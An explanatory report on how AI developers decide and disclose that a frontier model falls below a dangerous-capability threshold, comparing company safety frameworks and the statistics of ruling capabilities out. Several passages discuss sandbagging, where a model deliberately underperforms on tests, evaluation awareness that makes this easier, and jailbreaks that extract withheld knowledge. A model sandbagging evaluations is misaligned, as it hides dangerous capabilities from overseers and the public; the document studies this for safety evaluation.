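# Disclosing Decisions That an AI Model Falls Below a Danger Threshold

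## What a negative determination is

A negative determination is a developer's decision that an AI model falls below a named capability threshold and therefore doesn't need the safeguards tied to that threshold. Developers face this decision when they prepare to release a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. These models can write software, answer advanced science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same skills could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon.

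A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and what they would need from the AI.

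A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the underlying scheme an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. In the primer's main example, the model can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If a model can do this, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The company must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. Neither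 requirement applies to a model that lacks the capability, because the scheme is meant to spare harmless models difficult and costly measures.

Nobody can directly check whether a model falls below a danger threshold, because that would mean asking amateurs to build and release a weapon with its help. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), ask experts to probe the model for dangerous help (red-teaming), and sometimes run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that testers can observe whether a model helps with a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen, but not whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI. Developers have to use judgment to infer the real danger from the test results.

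### Model M and five statements about it

Model M is a fictional frontier model whose developer has adopted the Carnegie threshold for biological weapons. Before release, the developer gives Model M 200 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments and has outside biologists question it for a week.

The developer interprets the score using a rule from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests. In the standard's example, novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, since picking the right answer from a list is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, so further tests are needed.

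Model M scores 52%, and the biologists get nothing from it that they consider worrying. The developer makes a negative determination, deciding that Model M is below the threshold, and releases it without the extra safeguards. Readers could easily mistake four other statements for a negative determination. The first two rows of the table use the facts above about Model M, and the other three change them.

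| Statement | How it would read for Model M | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Negative determination | "We conclude that Model M is below the biological-weapons threshold." | The developer leaves them out |
| Low test score | "Model M answered 52% of the questions correctly; novices answer 60%." | Nothing follows from the score alone |
| Failure to rule the capability out | "Model M answered 71% correctly, and we cannot tell whether it is above the threshold." | The developer may apply them as a precaution |
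| Exclusion decision | "Model M is not much more capable than our last model, so we did not assess it against the threshold." | The developer leaves them out |
| Acceptable with safeguards | "Model M is above the threshold, and our safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level." | The developer applies them and relies on them |

A low score can have several causes. Model M may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to answer. The testers may have done poor elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and extra training. The score may also reflect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, either by the model itself or by a developer who tests it weakly on purpose. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it easier for the model to sandbag. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025),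 an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists refusals and deliberate underperformance among the things testers should rule out before they treat a low score as a lack of ability. Even without sandbagging, a score of 52% is only a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success on a task proves a model can do at least that much, but doesn't show how much more it can do. The score may also be a poor guide to whether the model crosses the threshold. In the illustration by McCaslin and colleagues, about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most weapon-makers would probably never use.

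Ruling a capability out means having enough evidence to conclude that the model lacks it, which is a stronger position than merely not having seen it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a search which finds no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) similarly argues that current tests readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. A developer may therefore have neither demonstrated the capability nor ruled it out. Several developers were in that position in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. This position resembles a negative determination in that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous,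 but a negative determination would not lead to heightened safeguards.

The two are also harder to distinguish than the definitions suggest. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that fully ruling out a dangerous capability will probably never be possible. If so, every negative determination leaves some doubt, and the developer has chosen how much to accept. With identical evidence about Model M, one company could announce that the model is below the threshold while another announced that it could not be sure. Anyone judging the decision needs to know the standard of proof as well as the score.

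An exclusion decision comes earlier, when a developer decides that a model need not be assessed against the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes two common grounds. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the models are specialized in a worrying way, such as by training mainly on biological sequences. Developers also typically exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad tests. This is often sensible, since a model weaker than one already found safe is probably safe as well. But if the developer misjudged Model M's predecessor, the decision to exclude Model M rests on the same mistake, and nobody will discover it from Model M because that model isn't assessed.

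In some borderline cases, developers run a new model on biology benchmarks only to confirm that it scores consistently lower than an older one. This is better classed as a negative determination, though one that takes little effort, because someone has tested the model on the dangerous subject and drawn a conclusion about the threshold. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, combines this kind of testing with criteria that don't involve testing for dangerous capabilities. It treats a model as safe if its general capability is behind the frontier, it scores well below leading models and human experts on low-cost benchmarks for the dangerous capabilities, and it had no special training on chemical or biological data.

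The last row of the table contains a different kind of claim. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes two ways to support a safety claim. A company can show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, or it can grant that the model may have them and show that it is safe anyway. A negative determination is a claim of the first kind. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a release, and because testers can measure a model with its safeguards switched on. Suppose Model M had scored 52% because it had been trained to refuse questions about pathogens and had declined a third of them. The score would then partly measure the refusals and be weak evidence of what the model knows, which a user might still extract with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around the restrictions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation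 Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests without safeguards matter even where users are very unlikely to evade the safeguards, because the tests prepare people for the worst case.

### What an outsider can see

If a developer finds that Model M is above the threshold, outsiders can see the effects. Filters block certain questions, users notice and complain, and outside researchers can attack the filters and report whether they worked. After a finding that the model is below the threshold, the public sees only a model without special safeguards. It would see the same thing after a careless determination, after an exclusion decision, or if the developer had never considered the matter.

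A developer need not write down a negative determination unless a law requires it. Developers who do so usually use the system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. They may give the evidence for the determination at length or assert the conclusion in a sentence. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

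A company usually finds out sooner if it has wrongly placed a model above the danger threshold than if it has wrongly placed one below it. Unnecessary safeguards are expensive, so the company has good reason to reconsider, and its customers will press it to. If it has wrongly left safeguards off, it may learn of the error only when a later tester finds capabilities that earlier tests missed, or when somebody misuses the model.

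### The costs of being wrong

A false negative is a finding that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. If the developer of Model M has made this mistake, anyone with access to the model can get expert advice on biological weapons without the barriers that the threshold was supposed to trigger. This might not lead to an attack, because few people want to carry one out and, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, controls on materials and DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker. But the possible losses are very large. As one reference point for a catastrophe, the primer cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and, by 2024, $13.8 trillion in lost economic output. Losses on that scale would fall on people who had no part in the decision and on the governments that had to respond. The developer's reputation would suffer and it might lose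 in court, but no company could compensate for that much damage. If the developer had published the weights, it also could not recall the model.

A false positive is a finding that a harmless model is above the threshold. The developer then pays for security and for the computing power that filters use, and may have to delay the release. The model may refuse to answer a biologist's legitimate question. If the company had planned to publish the weights, the public may lose access to an open model. These harms are more limited than those of a false negative, and they are mostly reversible if the company runs the model on its own servers, because further tests can justify lifting the safeguards.

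The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running another test. This is a good reason to test further, but it does not settle how a developer should decide if doubt remains after testing, because safeguards are much more burdensome than another test.

The party that decides therefore bears much of the burden of a false positive but only a small share of the harm from a false negative. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives do not align well with thorough risk assessment. This imbalance gives outsiders a reason to ask for the evidence behind a negative determination. It does not show that such determinations are usually wrong, since several companies took on the burden of safeguards in 2025 solely because they were unsure whether their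 models were dangerous.

### Three meanings of "disclose"

A duty to disclose a negative determination could mean, among other things, a duty to publish it, for instance in the system card. Independent scientists can then look for errors in the reasoning, but some details, such as the test questions, could help an attacker.

Registering means entering a planned test or a decision in a lasting record, ideally before anyone knows the result. For Model M, the developer would record the 200 questions as the test and 60% as the line before testing, and could not then quietly move the line to 70% after a disappointing score. Some developers already do something similar internally. The Frontier Model Forum describes teams that write down their methods and scoring criteria in advance to avoid fishing for a preferred result, though it says this can be undesirable in a young field where testers often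 discover an experiment's flaws while running it. A register can be public or closed.

Filing means handing the determination to an authority, which may keep it confidential. An agency could read Model M's full answers on dangerous topics, which should not appear in any system card, but the public would have to trust the agency to evaluate them well. The duties can also be combined. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

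The question is whether developers should have to do any of these things with their negative determinations and the evidence behind them, and whether any such duty should extend to exclusion decisions, where the evidence may be little more than a comparison with an earlier model.

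## How company safety frameworks decide that a model is below a threshold

Developers usually write the rules they use to decide whether their own models fall below a danger threshold. These rules define the threshold and specify which tests count, who decides, and how much the public can read. Companies have borrowed from one another's frameworks and use similar words, but their rules differ in ways that can change the decision.

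### OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow step by step, so this section applies it to Model M, the fictional model introduced earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model is High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development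 for a Critical model.

OpenAI first checks whether its framework covers the release. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, including Model M. Staff then run automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI intended to publish the weights, testers should also try retraining the model as an attacker might. OpenAI treats even the results of these tests as a lower bound on what users could eventually get the model to do.

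For Model M, the 200 troubleshooting questions would be the scalable evaluation and 60% the indicative threshold. Staff put the score of 52% in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Since the score is below the threshold, the group may conclude from it alone that Model M is not High and recommend no further action. It can order a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study, but it doesn't have to. A score of 71% would not by itself establish that Model M is High, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" and could decide that the test was flawed.

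The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree to it, and the company brings in independent evaluators only when it thinks the release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

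OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasoning for the release for "major deployments". It may redact or summarize these to protect safety or intellectual property. If OpenAI decides that a major new model is below a threshold, there should therefore be a public record of that decision, although OpenAI doesn't define "major".

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. This framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability thresholds for biology are still the same, almost word for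 word, with High renamed "Tier 2" and Critical renamed "Tier 3". OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, so it can't find a model below a threshold in that area. It thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. For models at that level, the 2025 version contained little beyond a call to halt development until OpenAI had specified what safeguards they would need.

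OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, and it kept using the old levels throughout the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra above the existing Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from mid-November, has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability. The card states that the Sol model "does not reach the High threshold" for self-improvement, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI has also been drafting rules for training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but it isn't clear whether these are part of the rewrite.

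### Anthropic

Anthropic has no equivalent of the 60% line. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, which could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Two other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, especially AI research.

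Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It named tests in advance until October 2024, then stopped, arguing that those tests could miss new risks or raise concern too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This argument has some merit, because a rule that cleared Model M for scoring 52% on 200 questions would be a bad rule if everybody knew the questions were out of date. But without a test and cutoff fixed in advance, outsiders have less to hold the company to and have to judge its whole argument.

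The argument appears in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination". After they approve the report, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models make the danger hard to avoid anyway.

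A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed by a set date. For each model, the company must give its evaluations and their results, and discuss whether it believes the model has crossed the thresholds. In effect, Anthropic has voluntarily promised to publish its decisions that a model is below a threshold, along with the evidence. It may redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which makes it harder for executives to use a redaction to hide an embarrassing result.

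Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If the company decides that none of its models has crossed this threshold, it does not have to get an outside review of the report containing that decision. The Trust can still request one, and Anthropic says it is working toward making reviews a regular practice. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and they state publicly whether they disagree with it and whether the public redactions were reasonable. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

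The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. Otherwise, crossing a threshold now leads mainly to planned protections and a published argument. Anthropic therefore avoids less by finding that a model is below a threshold than it did in 2025, which may slightly weaken the temptation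 to reach that finding.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first such level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set so that a model should cross it before reaching the critical level. After further review, staff can still decide that a model that crossed the alert threshold is below the critical level.

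In that version, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model above the level. The company also aims to inform governments if a model has reached a level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Neither step applies to models the company has placed below the level, where an outside check would be most useful for catching a mistaken verdict.

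Meta's February 2025 framework classifies models by how much they would contribute to a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely enable one of them, and "high" if it gives significant uplift without enabling one. Senior decision-makers at the company review the assessment. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model might fall outside the top category if people could already do the same harm with something else. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper biological threshold assumes a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. These fixed baselines prevent a company from excusing its model by pointing to a competitor's.

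xAI took another route in its August 2025 framework. Its criterion for biological and chemical weapons was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This tests whether the model refuses, so a pass says little about what it knows.

### Burdens of proof

Suppose Model M had scored 71%, and after further tests its developer thought there was a 20% chance that it was above the threshold. One possible rule requires safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out. A 20% chance is far too high for that, so Model M would need safeguards. Another rule requires them only once somebody has shown that the model has the capability, so Model M would be released without them. The two rules would agree if the chance were 0.1% or 99%, but they disagree about the uncertain cases in between, which several developers faced in 2025.

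Anthropic's October 2024 policy was of the stricter kind, since it called for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. The current policy is less definite. It requires a Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, but doesn't state how confident the company must be. The burden of proof now depends partly on how each threshold is worded. The sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that Anthropic's AI systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. To decide that its systems fall below this threshold, the company has to find such sabotage implausible, which is close to ruling it out. The threshold for helping novices make weapons has no such wording. A single policy can therefore set different burdens of proof for different dangers.

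OpenAI's position is also mixed. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group may clear a model on automated tests alone, and how strict this rule is depends on how low OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds. In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. This is the stricter rule in practice, but OpenAI gives it as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution" and doesn't promise to do so every time.

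The harm a false negative could cause favors the stricter rule, at least for biological weapons. But ruling a capability out gets harder as models improve, so a developer may end up either applying expensive safeguards to harmless models or declaring the capability ruled out on weak evidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. This seems sensible for borderline cases, because less then depends on an uncertain verdict.

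The frameworks seldom specify how much doubt a company will accept. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have improved substantially by adopting what others already did. Almost none of the frameworks included a numerical limit on how much risk the company would tolerate. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework. They also measure only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score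 badly. But a vague document makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's decision that a model is below a threshold, because they have to check it against that document.

### Models that companies don't assess separately

Suppose the developer of Model M follows Anthropic's policy and has analyzed Model M in a Risk Report. Two months later, it releases a successor, Model N. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it must analyze Model N separately at that point only if it determines that Model N is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. If the developer determines that Model N doesn't meet that standard, the policy doesn't require it to publish the determination, the comparison behind it or the name of the person who decided.

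The policy also leaves "significantly" undefined. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, had a numerical trigger. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. A number like this can be a poor guide to danger, but an outsider with the right data could dispute whether a company had passed it more easily than they could dispute a judgment about significance.

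The gap is temporary for public models, because Model N would appear in the next regular Risk Report, which covers everything the company has deployed. In the worst case this takes about seven months. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that cut-off could miss it and wait up to six more months for the next one. That is a long time for people to use a model whose dangers nobody has analyzed in public, though Anthropic may well discuss them earlier in a system card. The policy also guards against a long series of small improvements. The company has to compare each new model with those it has analyzed, so these improvements should eventually add up to a significant one.

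Models that a company uses only internally can go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's policy requires it to include such a model in a Risk Report if it determines that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Models that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this test. If Anthropic decides that another internal model doesn't meet it, the policy never requires the company to mention that model, and the public may not know that Anthropic made a decision.

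OpenAI makes similar decisions. It ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one it has already placed below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides when it's unclear whether the framework applies. Under the newer framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if their capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. Most of these exclusions are reasonable, but a one-line public note giving the comparison would take little effort and let others check it.

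### Thresholds that change

During 2026 Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds, one of them twice, after the complete rewrite in February. Its published reasons are short.

| Version | Threshold | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | Automated AI research | "Doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity | Readers could take the earlier wording either way |
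| 3.3 (May) | New chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic revised the threshold, which now asks whether a model can replace scarce specialists | To track the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4 (July) | Automated AI research | A constant or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools | Such a trend may continue without accelerating |

A numerical example shows the effect of the July change. Anthropic describes a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. But progress without AI tools might have slowed to threefold a year, with the tools keeping it at ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would yield 3 × 3 = 9, so AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without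 it. Under version 3.4, the company's models would still be below this part of the threshold in that case, because the overall rate would not have changed. Before July this was open to argument, which is why Anthropic revised the text.

The company's reasoning is defensible. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, not steady progress. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But people who worry about how much AI already contributes to research might have wanted a warning in this case, which the new wording won't provide.

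The biological threshold has changed too. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. The current wording concerns a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist. A model that sped up a state program already employing such specialists might have been above the old threshold but below the new one, while a model that let a private team do without them might have been below the old threshold but above the new one. The change therefore doesn't make the policy simply stricter or laxer, and a company's announcement that a model is "below the threshold" could mean different things under the two wordings.

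Anthropic's own descriptions of a change can also differ. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic wrote that the April revisions did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's changelog, it gives the same overall assessment but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to how it defines the AI research threshold. The difference shows no sign of bad faith, since Anthropic published both texts, but it means that readers can't rely on a summary to learn whether an old determination still holds.

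A developer that reports a negative determination should therefore name the version of the framework it applied, and preferably quote the threshold. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a model is below the threshold because it is weak or because the company has changed the threshold, and they can't compare two models assessed a few months apart. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online, several with the changes marked, so readers can look up the version that applied. OpenAI will face the same problem when it publishes its rewritten framework, because a model it placed below High under the 2025 version won't necessarily be below the threshold that replaces it.

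## How much testing it takes to conclude that a capability is absent

After settling the wording of a threshold, a developer still has to decide how much testing would show that a model falls below it. A failed test is weak evidence if a capable model would probably have failed too. Suppose testers ask Model M once to write a complete laboratory protocol, and the protocol doesn't work. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would also fail a single attempt 95% of the time, so this failure barely distinguishes a model that lacks the ability from one that shows it occasionally. Three hundred failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, and fairly simple statistics can show how much stronger.

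### Counting clean trials

Model M's score of 52% on the 200 multiple-choice questions is unlikely to be bad luck. A model whose true score was 60%, the level of the novices, would get 104 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. The developer then adds a more practical test, in which Model M has to write full protocols for harmless procedures that experts consider about as hard as a step in making a weapon. Graders mark each protocol as a success or a failure. Each attempt is a trial, and p is the model's true success rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of trials. The developer chooses a limit, p0, and wants to conclude that p is below it.

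In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers start by assuming that p is at least p0, the opposite of what the developer hopes to show. They reject this assumption only if a model with a success rate of p0 would do as badly as Model M no more than 5% of the time. The test is one-sided because the developer only needs to know that p isn't too high.

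If a model succeeds on each independent trial with probability p, it fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1995 advice to report an upper bound for complications that have not yet occurred.

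After 50 trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on Model M's success rate is 5.8%, and a stricter limit would take far more trials. A model that wrote a working protocol about once in 17 attempts would still have a 5% chance of producing none in 50.

| What the developer wants to conclude | Successes allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| p is below 5.8% | 0 | 50 |
| p is below 1% | 0 | 299 |
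| p is below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| p is below 1% for each of five capabilities | 0 | 459 for each, 2,295 in all |
| p is below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The third row is useful because a nearly harmless model can succeed by chance. If Model M's true success rate were 0.1%, it would have a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial version, which allows no successes, and a 92% chance of passing the 473-trial version, which allows one. A test's power is its chance of reaching the right conclusion when the capability is below the limit.

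The developer has to pick one of these versions before it starts. If it plans 299 trials but extends the run to 473 whenever it sees one success, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential test, which is a valid way to stop early or continue. After each trial, the testers calculate how much better the results so far fit a low success rate than a high one, and they stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantee.

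The fourth row covers a developer that tests for several dangers at once. If Model M were exactly at the limit for five separate capabilities, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance would be 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by five, which limits each test to a 1% chance of wrongly clearing the model and raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 459. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also work out a related correction, named after Simes.

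### Choosing the limit

Even a 1% success rate per attempt can give a user a high chance of succeeding at least once, because the user can try repeatedly. With 200 independent attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. The Carnegie threshold refers to a substantial chance of success, say above 10%. To keep the chance of even one success in 200 attempts below 10%, the success rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.053%, and showing that would take roughly 5,700 trials with no successes.

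Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognize a success. Someone who asks a model for software to break into a computer can run each version and see whether it works. A novice with 200 protocols for a biological weapon, two of which work, may have to spend weeks in a laboratory testing each one, so the 87% overstates the danger for biological weapons. The limit therefore has to be based on the threat model, and one that suits biological weapons may be much too lax for cyberattacks.

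Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them, though this doesn't show that any of the models were dangerous. Readers can easily overlook that a test was too small when a report gives only the conclusion.

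Kaur is more positive about what tests can do. Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined have enough prompts to support a limit of 1%, if the prompts count as independent. None has enough for 0.1%, because the largest contains 2,100. Most of these suites measure how often a model gives harmful answers, not how capable it is, but the same arithmetic applies. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would shift the odds toward safety by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence rather than ask for bigger benchmarks.

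### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but testers often run a few tasks many times. Suppose the developer gets its 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If Model M always did the same thing on the same task, the repeats would add no information, and the upper bound would be 9.5%, the bound for 30 trials, instead of 1%. For weaker correlation, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.9%. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, though the correlation certainly raises the bound.

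Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. They reported that four of the prompts had produced a worrying response. For one of these prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad. A reader can work out the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

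The same problem affects red-teaming. By Kaur's count, an expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Three biologists who question Model M separately for a week have run at most three.

Three trials can still be informative if they would almost certainly have revealed the capability in a model that had it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign finds the danger 90% of the time in a model that has it and raises a false alarm 10% of the time in a model that doesn't. A single clean campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If each prompt in a fixed set caught a dangerous model only once in a thousand tries, and a safe one half as often, it would take about 4,400 prompts to match that. But nobody can know the 90% detection rate without a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Model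 M's developer could have the same biologists question such a model under the same conditions. If they missed the danger half the time, their clean week with Model M would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers catch them. Even a good control would give a misleading detection rate if Model M underperformed on purpose and the reference model didn't.

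More trials also can't fix a poor choice of task. The upper bound applies to the tasks in the test. It carries over to real weapon-making only if a model that fails the test task is also unable to do the dangerous one, a condition defined in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). This favors test tasks that are easier than the real one, such as Model M's multiple-choice questions. A model that fails a very hard test might still be able to do something easier that is also dangerous.

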